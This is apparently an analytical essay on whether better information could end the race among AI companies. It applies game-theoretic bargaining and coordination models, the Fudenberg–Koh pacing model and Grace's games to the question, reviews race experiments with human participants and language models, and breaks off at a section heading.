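# Which causes of coordination failure over AI better information could fix

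## Coordination failure and the kinds of information that might prevent it

A coordination failure is an outcome that every party likes less than another outcome they could have reached together. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Writers apply it to arms races, overfishing and, increasingly, the competition among companies and states to build advanced AI. In that competition, racing means developing AI as fast as possible, and pacing means developing it no faster than safety work can keep up.

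The leaders of several of the biggest AI companies said in September 2026 that development needs to slow down. Any of them could slow its own development at any time, but their proposals depend on mutual collaboration, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, Associated Press, 2026). Two of the companies have since slowed a little on their own. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported a six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run and a September pause at OpenAI, which OpenAI said hurt its competitive position. The companies have not slowed down together. Eleven weeks after the first statements, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

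Whether this counts as a coordination failure depends on what the companies would choose if everyone else joined in, which is less clear than the statements suggest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants to slow down but calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. Others doubt the motive. Axios quoted David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calling Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giants can afford and startups cannot. A company that would keep racing even if all the others slowed has not failed to coordinate, so there is a failure to explain only if the main companies mean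 what they say. If they do, why would parties who all prefer the slower course fail to take it?

### The range of deals that beats a contest

Political scientists have long asked why states fight when both sides know beforehand that war is costly and could instead agree on roughly the division that fighting would produce. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) puts the question in a simple form. Two states, A and B, dispute something that they can divide in any proportion, with its total value set to 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*. Fighting costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*, in the same units as the prize.

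A can then expect *p* − *a* from fighting, and will prefer any larger share. B can expect 1 − *p* − *b*, and will prefer any deal that leaves it more than that, which is to say any deal that gives A less than *p* + *b*. So both sides do better than fighting whenever

*p* − *a* < A's share < *p* + *b*.

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, the total cost of the contest, so there is always room for a deal if fighting costs something. Suppose the prize is worth 1, A would win with probability 0.8, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. A then expects 0.7 from a war and B expects 0.1. Any deal that gives A between 0.7 and 0.9 is better for both sides because it divides the 0.2 that a war would destroy.

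Even when two sides would both profit from fighting, both can do better by dividing the prize peacefully, so the profit from fighting is not enough to explain why they fail to coordinate. *Causes of War* (Slantchev 2005), an international relations lecture, gives an example in which two actors dispute territory worth $10 billion. A has a 65% chance of winning it, and fighting would cost A $2 billion and B $1 billion. A can therefore expect to gain $4.5 billion from war and B $2.5 billion, for a total of $7 billion. A peaceful division would distribute the full $10 billion, so both could receive what they expect from war and share another $3 billion.

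Fearon used the same reasoning to challenge the common view that wars happen because no authority stands above states to prevent them. The lack of such an authority leaves states free to fight, but does not explain why they would do so when a settlement would leave both sides better off. Similarly, the AI race may have an enormous prize and nobody in charge, as people often say, but neither would explain why the racers fail to find a deal they would all prefer.

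Fearon's bargaining range depends on three assumptions: there is some true probability that A would win, neither side likes gambling over the stakes, and they can divide the stakes as finely as they like. He then identified three reasons rational leaders might still fail to reach a deal. They may have private information about their own strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, so neither knows what the other would accept. They may face a commitment problem, in which a deal that both prefer fails because at least one side would later gain by breaking it. Or the stakes may be indivisible, so none of the available settlements falls inside the range. Fearon thought this last explanation was logically sound but less compelling than the other two.

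Parts of Fearon's argument about war apply only loosely to a race to build AI. Much of the expected loss from racing comes from the chance of disaster, so the width of the range of acceptable deals depends on how dangerous each side believes racing to be. A company that thinks the danger is slight will see a narrow range, though not an empty one if it expects to lose anything else by racing. Fearon also treated each state as a single decision-maker. He set aside the case in which leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, although he thought that case very important in practice. An AI disaster could fall mostly on people who work for none of the companies. If a company's managers count only the company's own losses, which are smaller than everyone's combined, they will turn down deals that the public would want them to accept.

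### A game for two companies

Knowing that a better deal exists doesn't tell us what each side will do when it has to choose alone. A small game with invented numbers illustrates this.

Two companies each choose to slow down or race to build advanced AI, which is worth 100 in total. If both make the same choice, each gets 50. If only one races, it pulls ahead and gets 80, and the other gets 20. Each company that races causes a disaster with probability *q*, independently of the other, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. The probability of avoiding disaster is therefore 1 − *q* if one company races and (1 − *q*)² if both do.

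Suppose first that the rival slows. Slowing too is worth 50 for certain, and racing is worth 80 × (1 − *q*). Racing is better when 1 − *q* is more than 50/80, or when *q* is below 0.375.

Now suppose that the rival races. Slowing is worth 20 × (1 − *q*), because the rival's racing endangers both companies, and racing is worth 50 × (1 − *q*)². Racing is better as long as 50 × (1 − *q*) is more than 20, which means *q* is below 0.6. It takes more danger to deter a company from racing here than when the rival slows, because a company that has fallen behind has only 20 to lose.

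Three values of *q* illustrate the three zones that result.

| Danger from each racer (*q*) | If the rival slows: slow / race | If the rival races: slow / race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 / 64 | 16 / 32 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 0.5 | 50 / 40 | 10 / 12.5 | Do what the rival does |
| 0.7 | 50 / 24 | 6 / 4.5 | Slow, whatever the rival does |

When *q* is below 0.375 the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best to race whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. At *q* = 0.2 they end up with 32 each when they could have had 50. Both racing is the only equilibrium, that is, the only set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone. (With many companies in place of two, a competition of this kind goes by the name of a multipolar trap.)

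When *q* is between 0.375 and 0.6, the game is a stag hunt, in which each company does best to slow if the other slows and to race if the other races. It has two equilibria in which each company makes a definite choice: both slow, or both race. At *q* = 0.5, a company that raced while the other slowed would give up a sure 50 for an expected 40, and one that slowed while the other raced would get 10 instead of 12.5. The companies can get stuck racing even though each would willingly switch to slowing if the other did too.

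Above 0.6, racing is so dangerous that a company does best to slow down even if its rival keeps racing. The only equilibrium is then for both to slow down.

For any *q* above zero, each company does better if both slow than if both race, so both would prefer to slow together in all three zones. Each zone also has a bargaining range. At *q* = 0.2, each company expects 32 from a race, so both prefer any division of the 100 that gives each more than 32. An even split is in the middle of that range, but it is not an equilibrium, because each company would still race if it chose on its own.

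The exact boundaries depend on the payoffs. If a lone racer got 60 instead of 80, leaving 40 for the other, then whatever the rival did, racing would be best only for *q* below about 0.17 and slowing would be best for *q* above 0.2. If it got 95, those boundaries would move to about 0.47 and 0.9. A company will therefore accept more danger before slowing when it can win more by racing alone. The game also assumes that the companies are identical, that they choose only once, and that slowing is perfectly safe. None of this is true of real developers, and 0.375 is not an estimate of any real threshold.

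### Four meanings of better information

People who propose to fix the race with better information could mean any of four things, and each affects the game differently.

An *estimate* concerns a fact that nobody yet knows, such as *q*, the true probability of disaster. Forecasts and experiments can only narrow the guesses. A better estimate changes behaviour when it moves the companies' figure for *q* across a boundary between one game and another. If both companies thought that *q* was 0.1 and learn that it is 0.3, they keep racing, though with a clearer view of the risk. If they learn that it is 0.5, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. A better estimate can also lead companies to race. If both are slowing because they put *q* at 0.7, and better research lowers the figure to 0.3, both will start to race, and each will then expect a payoff of about 25 instead of 50.

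*Disclosure* differs from estimation because someone already knows the fact. A company knows how capable its unreleased models are, how well its safeguards work, or how much it would give up to avoid losing, but its rival does not. The company could easily share such facts if it wanted to and the rival had reason to believe it. This is why Fearon wrote that the cause of war "cannot be simply lack of information, but whatever it is that prevents its disclosure". Disclosure therefore requires a reason to tell the truth or some way of checking, rather than the research that an estimate needs.

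*Observation* means seeing what a side does, such as whether it has started a large training run or kept to an agreed limit. It has to be repeated because conduct can change, and a company that learns of a rival's change several months later may be too late to respond. The embedded evaluators proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) would mostly provide observation. They would be outside experts with employee-like access, and part of their job would be to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments. In the game, observation is most useful in the stag hunt, where each company wants to do whatever the other is doing. It does not help by itself in the prisoner's dilemma, where a company at *q* = 0.2 that sees its rival slow down will race and get 64.

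The remaining meaning is *common knowledge*, which exists when everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Without it, two companies can both know the truth and still race. Suppose that *q* is 0.5, that both companies used to believe it was 0.2, and that each has just discovered the true figure in private. Each would now slow if the other did. But each assumes that the other still believes 0.2, and a company that believes 0.2 will race whatever the other does. So each expects the other to race, and at *q* = 0.5 the best response is to race too.

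Telling each company, again in private, that the other has found out still leaves room for doubt. The first company now knows that the second knows, but it supposes the second still thinks the first believes the figure is 0.2. It therefore thinks the second will expect it to race, and will race in response, so it races too. A public announcement that each company sees the other hear removes all these doubts. It does not guarantee a slowdown, because both racing is still an equilibrium at *q* = 0.5, but neither company has a reason anymore to think the other is bound to race.

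### The full-information test and binding causes

One way to sort these cases is to ask whether a failure would remain if all parties knew the relevant facts and knew that the others knew them. We call this the full-information test.

In Fearon's simplest bargaining model, missing information is what prevents a settlement. A takes as large a share as it likes, and B either accepts this or fights. If all the payoffs are common knowledge, A takes the most that B will tolerate, which is 0.9 in the example with *p* = 0.8 and costs of 0.1, and there is no war. This outcome is hard on B, but it wastes nothing. If A is unsure how much fighting would cost B, it has to weigh the gain from taking a larger share against the greater risk of war, and under broad conditions its best choice carries some chance of war.

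The results for the two-company game are less uniform. At *q* = 0.2, full information doesn't stop the race, since the companies already know everything about the game and race because of what they know. At *q* = 0.7, there is no failure under full information, so if two companies are racing anyway, at least one of them must be wrong about the danger or about what it stands to gain. In the stag hunt, full information about the payoffs makes the better outcome attainable, but the companies may still remain in the worse one, each waiting for the other.

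The test assumes that the facts reach everyone and that everyone believes them, which limits what a favourable result can show. Slantchev counts asymmetric information among the rational causes of war, which he describes as ones that no amount of goodwill, communication or mutual understanding would remedy. Communication can fail here because two parties with good reasons to bluff can talk at length and learn nothing from each other. So even when a failure would vanish under full information, we still need to ask what keeps the information from getting across and whether any tool can change that.

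Coordination failure usually has several causes at once, and it matters which of them are binding. A binding cause is enough by itself to block cooperation, so removing the others changes nothing. Suppose that *q* is really 0.5, but both companies believe it is 0.2, and neither can see what the other is doing. If they were given perfect monitoring, each would see the other racing and neither would slow down, because their mistaken belief about the danger is binding. If that belief were then corrected publicly, each company could use the monitoring to see that the other had slowed, which is all it needs to know to slow as well.

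A coordination failure can have more than one binding cause at the same time, and removing only one of them will seem to accomplish nothing. Better information can end the failure only if it deals with every binding cause. If one of those causes is the payoffs themselves, as when *q* really is 0.2, the companies will keep racing however much they learn. Someone who tested monitoring while both companies believed *q* was 0.2 would see no effect and might well conclude that it doesn't work and scrap it, leaving the companies without monitoring when their estimates changed.

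## Racing when everyone knows the same facts

The full-information test is whether AI companies would still race if they all knew the same facts. If they would, that part of the problem comes from their payoffs, and no forecast or inspection could remove it. Anyone who wants to stop the race has to change those payoffs.

### The multipolar trap

In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Alexander (2014) named races of this kind multipolar traps. Several parties compete for something, and one finds that it can compete better by giving up something else they all value. The others must then give it up too, or lose out to those who already have. As *Notes From Moloch* retells the argument, everyone ends up about as competitive as before, but without the thing they gave up.

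One of his examples is the competition for houses near good schools. A family that takes a second job can outbid its neighbours, so the neighbours take second jobs too. The same families end up in the same houses, with less time at home. No family has made a mistake, because each would need the second job to keep up even if it knew exactly how this would end. A report on the harm that second jobs do would therefore not free them, though a ban on second jobs would.

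The psychologist Robyn Dawes made a similar point in 1980 about what he called social dilemmas, which persist even when people fully understand the harm they do together. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) draws on Dawes to list five conditions that make a trap, and concludes that AI development meets them all. It is a preliminary working paper, but the list is useful for checking the claim.

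Three of the conditions are easy to accept: there are several developers, each one's racing endangers the others, and nobody can yet enforce a slowdown. The other two are harder to accept: each developer must do better by racing whatever the others do, and all of them must be better off if they all hold back. In the two-company game, both of these conditions held when *q* was 0.2, but when *q* was 0.5 racing was no longer always the better choice, so whether AI development is a trap depends on numbers such as *q*. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong that disputes the usual comparison, has sliders that let readers set their own estimate of the chance of doom.

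Alexander's trap also depends on those who hold back losing so badly that they give in or disappear. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI says it lost ground by pausing, but Anthropic delayed a training run and is still one of the leaders. The trap is much harder to escape if even a small delay can ruin a company, for example because the first company to arrive takes everything.

### Two firms and a moving safety line

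*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model that helps with the two doubtful conditions. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from zero (a pause) to one (top speed). Safety, meaning the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than top speed. As long as neither firm's capability is ahead of safety, no disaster can happen. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster arrives given that none has happened yet, depends on how far the leader is ahead of safety.

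Each firm sees the other's capability and the state of safety at once, and both know how the hazard works. The model therefore grants full information from the start. At any moment before a disaster, a firm's profit is

exp(*α* × its own capability − *β* × its rival's capability).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| *g* | Speed at which safety advances, where top development speed is 1 | 1/2 |
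| *α* | How strongly a firm's profit grows with its own capability | 2 |
| *β* | How strongly its profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows | 1 |
| *r* | Discount rate: how much less a firm values profit that comes later | 3 |
| *λ* | Hazard while the leader is ahead of safety | varies |

With these values, one more unit of capability multiplies a firm's profit by about 7.4 and divides its rival's by about 2.7. If both advance by one unit, both profits grow by a factor of about 2.7.

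Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of playing. In the first, both firms race at top speed whatever happens. In the second, which they call pacing, tied firms stay level with safety and pause if they are slightly ahead of it. A firm that has pulled ahead of its rival can also wait for it to catch up. Their Theorem 1 has three cases and covers equilibria in which a firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and the state of safety. If the hazard changes with distance, they replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety line worth the same.

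- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium of this kind has two firms that start level with safety pace forever.
- If it lies between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the extra rate of profit growth that two tied firms both get by racing instead of pacing. It equals (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because racing makes their capabilities grow faster by 1 − *g*, and each unit of capability that both gain raises each firm's profit at the rate *α* − *β*. The hazard is the rate at which they lose everything, so both firms do better racing together than pacing together whenever the hazard is below the cutoff. If racing added growth at a rate of 0.2 a year, or about 22%, both firms would do better to race at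 any hazard below 0.2 a year, even though a hazard of 0.2 means about an 18% chance of disaster every year.

A rival also can't hold such a firm back by showing restraint. When the two are tied, a firm that races sets the frontier by itself, so the danger is the same whether or not its rival races, and the firm earns more if its rival is slower. It can always get at least the racing payoff by racing, so it won't accept less.

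The upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up by pacing when its rival's course stays the same. Above this cutoff, a firm that is level with safety and ahead of its rival gains by slowing down for a while, even if the rival will race regardless. There is no danger during the slowdown, and that is worth more to the firm than the part of its lead it loses.

### The three cases in numbers

Fudenberg and Koh use the values in the table in an example where the hazard rises with distance. With a constant hazard, we can do the sums by hand. The cutoffs are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. Pacing together is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) = 1/2.5 = 0.4 to each firm, in units of its initial profit. Racing together is worth 1/(*r* − *α* + *β* + *λ*) = 1/(2 + *λ*).

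| Hazard (*λ*) | Both pace | Both race | Race while the rival keeps pacing regardless | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.400 | 0.455 | 0.588 | Racing only |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.357 | 0.435 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 | Pacing only |

In the first row, both firms race, and each gets 0.455, more than the 0.4 it would get if both paced. Both know that a race at this hazard will eventually end in disaster, but for them the profits made before then outweigh the loss. By the definition we have been using, this is not a coordination failure between the firms, because pacing is not an outcome they would both prefer, so any failure is between the firms and everybody else.

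In the second row, both firms prefer pacing, but a firm that raced while its rival kept pacing would get 0.435 instead of 0.4. If each firm had to choose once and for all, this would be a prisoner's dilemma. But each can respond to the other's moves. A firm that starts racing can expect its rival to race too, which leaves it with about 0.357, so it keeps pacing. This makes the game close to a stag hunt, with racing still possible. Pacing holds only if the firms see each other's moves quickly, and Fudenberg and Koh find that it is harder to sustain when there is a lag.

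In this model, payoffs alone never keep two fully informed firms from a slower course that both want, because the two doubtful conditions for a trap never hold at the same time. When racing is a firm's best choice whatever its rival does, both firms also prefer racing to pacing. They can pace when both prefer to, provided each trusts the other to respond in kind.

This conclusion holds only if the firms do not start too far ahead of safety. To get back to the safety line they have to pause, forgoing growth while their existing capabilities keep producing risk. At a hazard of 0.8, two tied firms would rather race on than wait once they are more than about 0.05 units of capability ahead of safety. Racing firms cover that distance in a tenth of a unit of time. The middle row therefore offers little comfort to people who believe that AI is already well ahead of safety.

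Faster safety research would help even if firms already knew everything. If safety advanced at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would drop from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.1 and 0.2. Firms that move at the speed of safety would then give up less growth, so a smaller danger would be enough to make pacing worth it. But when the hazard rises steadily with distance, racing remains an equilibrium for some range of low hazards, however close the speed of safety comes to top speed.

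Fudenberg and Koh prove that a low hazard always leads to an endless race when strategies depend on the whole history of play, but only if *r* + *λ* is above a certain level, which is 5 in this example. With *r* at 3, the sum is below that level, so we can't conclude that the race would never end. We do know that the firms will not pace forever from the safety line when the hazard is below 0.5. The table applies only once both firms know the true hazard, because a better estimate can move them from one row to another.

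### Losses that the firms do not count

In a disaster, the firms in this model lose only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if firms also took some of society's losses into account, pacing would be easier to support and firms would race in fewer cases. They don't say how much difference this would make, but we can get an idea by adding such a loss to the constant-hazard example.

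If a disaster also harmed outsiders by ten times what a pacing firm is worth, and each firm had to count all of that harm, the hazard above which firms would rather pace together than race together would fall from 0.5 to about 0.065. If the harm were a hundred times the firm's worth, the threshold would fall to about 0.007. In that case, at hazards between about 0.007 and 0.5, firms that count only their own losses will race, although they would pace if they had to count the harm to outsiders.

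A factor of a hundred may be too low. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that American policymakers put on a life. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per head. For 300 million people, this comes to $30 trillion. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so it has no reason of its own to spend anything like that sum.

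Outsiders would also gain from faster AI, for example through new medicines, and the firms would not collect all of those gains as profit. The calculations above leave these benefits out, so they overstate how often the public would want the firms to pace. Where the hazard is low enough, the public might even want the firms to go faster than they do.

Companies may also care about outsiders more than the model allows. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to Alexander, objects that he seems to assume completely selfish behaviour, and that his pessimism weakens if people are only 95% selfish. The example partly supports this. If the harm to others is a hundred times the firm's worth and the firm gives it a weight of 5%, the point at which pacing becomes better for the firms jointly falls from 0.5 to about 0.11. A little concern for others therefore removes most of the racing zone if the harm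 is large enough. But both firms need to have that concern, and it has to affect their actual decisions.

The people who run a company or a state can have personal reasons to race that the company or state doesn't share. Fearon left such leaders out of his argument about war, but they can easily matter in a race. A founder may want the fame of being first much more than the shareholders want the extra profit, which amounts to a higher *α* in the model. If *α* is 3 for the people who decide and 2 for the company, the cutoffs rise from 0.5 and 1.0 to 1.0 and 1.5. At a hazard of 0.8, two companies whose shareholders would be better off pacing would then race. When the hazard grows with distance, leaders who expect to be gone in a few years add to the problem, because they give little weight to the worst of the danger, which comes later.

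A founder can know precisely how likely a disaster is and how much it would harm everyone else, and still gain from racing because others would bear that harm. Liability or a tax could make the company pay for some of it. Better estimates might help voters and courts decide on such measures, but would not by themselves change the founder's incentive to race.

### Races with a finish line

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profits continue as long as there is no disaster, and nobody ever wins the race. Many people instead see the AI race as a contest to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. The trap is harder to escape in such a contest.

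In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI brings doom. They find that when the industry is split among more firms, a larger share of its total resources goes into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more dangerous when it does.

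They also find a critical market size, below which firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which they race even though achieving it has a negative expected value. Racing at a loss makes sense if a firm that drops out is still exposed to whatever the winner builds, because it would give up its chance at the prize and avoid very little of the harm. Unlike the two firms that race happily at a hazard of 0.2, these firms would have been better off if nobody had raced, so they are in Alexander's trap and can know that they are.

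Since the cause is the structure of the market, most of the remedies that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider would change that structure, for example by merging firms, regulating their resources or letting a cautious public developer enter. They also consider commitment devices. They claim only that these remedies can improve welfare in some circumstances. Giving firms more resources, for instance, always speeds up the arrival of AGI, but it can make AGI safer or more dangerous depending on which side of the critical size the market is on. Mergers would also please the large companies, which is what worries people who suspect the pacing proposals of regulatory capture.

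States may be in a similar position. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the United States and China are speeding up their AI investment while acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe, when standard investment theory favors waiting if a project is very uncertain. Tan explains this with a preemption game, in which each side moves early to get there before the other. The explanation is plausible, but two governments that both acknowledge a danger may still disagree a great deal about how large it is, so this is not a clear case of racing under full information.

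How much of the racing payoffs alone can explain therefore depends on whether a firm can win permanently. If a lead only brings extra profit until a rival catches up, informed firms can both hold back when that benefits them both, because each can threaten to race if the other does. That threat may not work if the first firm to arrive wins permanently, since the rival's response could come too late.

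### What people do in a race with known rules

People don't always behave as an equilibrium predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and also paid more that round. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

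Unsafe play carried the risk of a setback, which would wipe out a winner's earnings. The risk was 10, 60 or 90%, depending on the group, for someone who had played unsafe in every round, and half that for someone who had done so in half of the rounds. Players knew these rules and saw each other's moves and progress, so their information was fairly close to complete. The main regressions cover 338 participants in 172 pairs.

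Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, players in both groups chose unsafe development 56% of the time. Participants' risk preferences, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices either. Fernández Domingos and Han later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which played unsafe 64% of the time, so risk may have made some difference at the low end.

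The rules partly explain this. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, against a rival who always plays safe, a player who also plays safe throughout ties and earns 59 points. A player who makes a single unsafe move wins the whole prize instead of half. If the maximum risk is 90%, that move carries a 10% risk of a setback and expected earnings are about 99 points. If the maximum is 60%, the risk is about 7% and expected earnings are about 103 points. Getting slightly ahead is therefore well worth the risk in both groups, and raising the maximum risk hardly changes that.

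The other findings are exploratory, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after their predictions had failed. The clearest is that players followed their rival. The odds of a player making an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just made one, after allowing for the player's position in the race and earlier moves. Players who opened with an unsafe move also tended to play unsafe later.

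The evidence is weaker for falling behind, the factor emphasized in the title. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe. This result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, by contrast, those ahead were estimated to be more likely to play unsafe again. These associations also don't show that a rival's move caused the response, since each move depends on everything that came before it.

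The risk in this experiment was also private, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk and won. An AI disaster would also hurt the rival and people who were never in the race. We can't tell from this experiment whether people would hold back more when their choices endanger others. We also can't tell how much of the unsafe play came from competition, because every participant had a competitor and there was no group without one for comparison. Still, the results are some evidence that people in a race respond more to each other than to the size of the danger, which fits the idea that a race can go on among people who know the risks.

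Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, unsafe play ranged from 17% for one model to 83% for another, compared with 56% for the human participants. The models also differed in how they responded to their rivals. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what humans and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but for GPT-5-nano the gap between the players mattered much more. A sentence in the prompt describing the company's executive as more or less inclined to take risks could shift unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

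The models may not have understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, which was not among the seven they compared with people. It recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the game only 37% of the time. These results are exploratory too, and the game again has no shared harm. For now, the results are a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for the people who run AI companies.

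Looser evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which people play governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects three facilitators' reflections on 43 games. Races between the companies generally emerged, and players often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. These are the impressions of people who ran a game designed partly to raise awareness of AI risk, so we can't use them to estimate how often real companies would behave this way. But the facilitators thought that changing how companies develop AI takes more than giving them information. In their games, cooperation usually came only when a government stepped in, for example by nationalising the companies or forming partnerships with them.

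## Disagreement about how dangerous advanced AI is

The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know exactly how the hazard works, but real developers have to guess, and their guesses differ widely. Two companies can therefore race because one of them thinks the danger is small, even if both would slow down if they knew the true level of danger.

Nobody knows the probability that advanced AI will cause a disaster, so disagreement about it is a different problem from Fearon's private information. A company could show a rival all its files, and the two could still disagree because they interpret the same evidence differently.

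*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. You know that one of its six sides has a star and that as many as four might. 1/6 is a reasonable answer if someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, but you might say 4/6 if they ask whether one could. Suppose the evidence about AI is like this die, and two careful companies put *q* at 1/6 and 4/6. In the two-company game, the first would race and the second would slow, whatever their rivals did.

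In theory, talking should help resolve this disagreement. The mathematician Robert Aumann showed that rational people with the same prior beliefs must arrive at the same estimate once their current estimates are common knowledge. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that it is doubtful that people start with the same beliefs, and that it can be hard to make everyone's honest estimate common knowledge. The result of the full-information test therefore depends on what counts as full information. Everyone would agree if they knew the true *q*, but nobody can supply that number, and they might still disagree if they only had all the evidence that exists.

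### One company at 0.2 and one at 0.5

Suppose company A believes *q* is 0.2, company B believes it is 0.5, and each knows what the other believes. A will race whatever B does. B would slow if A did, but it knows A won't. Racing is then worth 12.5 to B, while slowing is worth 10. So both race, although each would prefer that both slowed.

| A believes | B believes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Both race |
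| 0.5 | 0.5 | Both slow or both race |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Both race |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | A races alone |

Whether ending the disagreement helps A and B coordinate depends on which view they come to share. If A is persuaded that advanced AI is as dangerous as B believes, they could slow down together, though they still might not. If B is instead persuaded that it is as safe as A believed, they will agree but keep racing.

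B could also pay A to slow down. By its own estimate, A expects 64 from racing while B slows and 50 if both slow, so an extra 15 would be enough. B would keep 35, much more than the 12.5 it expects from a race. This could work even if A doesn't change its mind. But B must be able to see that A has slowed, and A has a reason to exaggerate its optimism to get paid.

The problem gets worse with more companies, because the least worried one determines how much danger everyone faces, an effect known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each of ten companies has an independent 20% chance of underestimating the danger so badly that it races whatever the others do. The chance that at least one does so is about 89%. A sensible company could correct for this by asking why it is less worried than the others, much as a careful bidder at an auction considers that the winner has often overestimated the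 prize's value.

### Whether a worried company has any reason to race

If coordination fails because some companies underestimate the danger, convincing them may be enough. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, thinks this is more promising than people assume. She points out that almost nobody eats sand, even without a treaty against it, because people know it is bad for them. If AI is so dangerous that building it is a bad bet for the builder, spreading good information could likewise stop most people from building it. It would still not stop people who are irrational or have unusual values.

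Grace compares three games in which two players choose whether to build. Building costs 1, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, which is worth 10. In her "suicide race", any building destroys what both players have. In the third game, this happens with a probability of 50%. Her rules give each player these payoffs:

| Game | Neither builds | Only you build | Only your rival builds | Both build |
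|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| 50% chance of doom | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

Building is always the better choice in the arms race and never in the suicide race. If your rival builds in the suicide race, you lose whether or not you build, so building only adds its own cost. At 50%, the game is a stag hunt.

With these payoffs, building is always best when the chance of doom is below 45%, and never best when it is above 90%. This weakens the comparison with sand, because few people are that pessimistic. Grace cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%, which would still make her game an arms race.

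But Grace says the numbers are made up, and the loss from extinction is surely more than ten times the cost of building. If the ratio were 100 instead of 10, the lower boundary would fall from 45% to about 8%, so two players could hold back together even when the risk of extinction is much smaller. The upper boundary would stay at 90%, because if your rival builds anyway, you face the same chance of extinction whatever you do, and caring more about extinction gives you no extra reason to hold back alone.

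A friend in one of Grace's dialogues makes a similar point, arguing that you should race if there is even a small chance of surviving, the other side will build anyway, and the future would be slightly better in your hands. Grace answers that you could put your effort into safety instead, which can help whoever wins. In one example from her spreadsheet model, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and giving full priority to safety cuts your chance of arriving first from 50% to zero. Full safety is still your best choice, even though unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, because half of your safety work carries over to your rival, and this is worth more than your chance of winning with an unsafe system.

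Grace doesn't think her models are very good, and claims only that it is far from obvious whether a worried party should speed up. Her example also depends on the rival using the safety work. The case for racing is much stronger if the rival ignores that work or never sees it. The case is weaker if each additional racer adds to the danger, as in the two-company game, where a company does best to slow down alone once *q* is above 0.6.

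Grace also guessed, without much evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs of the danger would bring a decent slowdown. Several of those leaders now call for a slowdown, with little result so far. They may not mean it, or they may be in a stag hunt, where each is worried enough to slow down if the others do but not to slow down alone.

### Experiments with a hidden threshold

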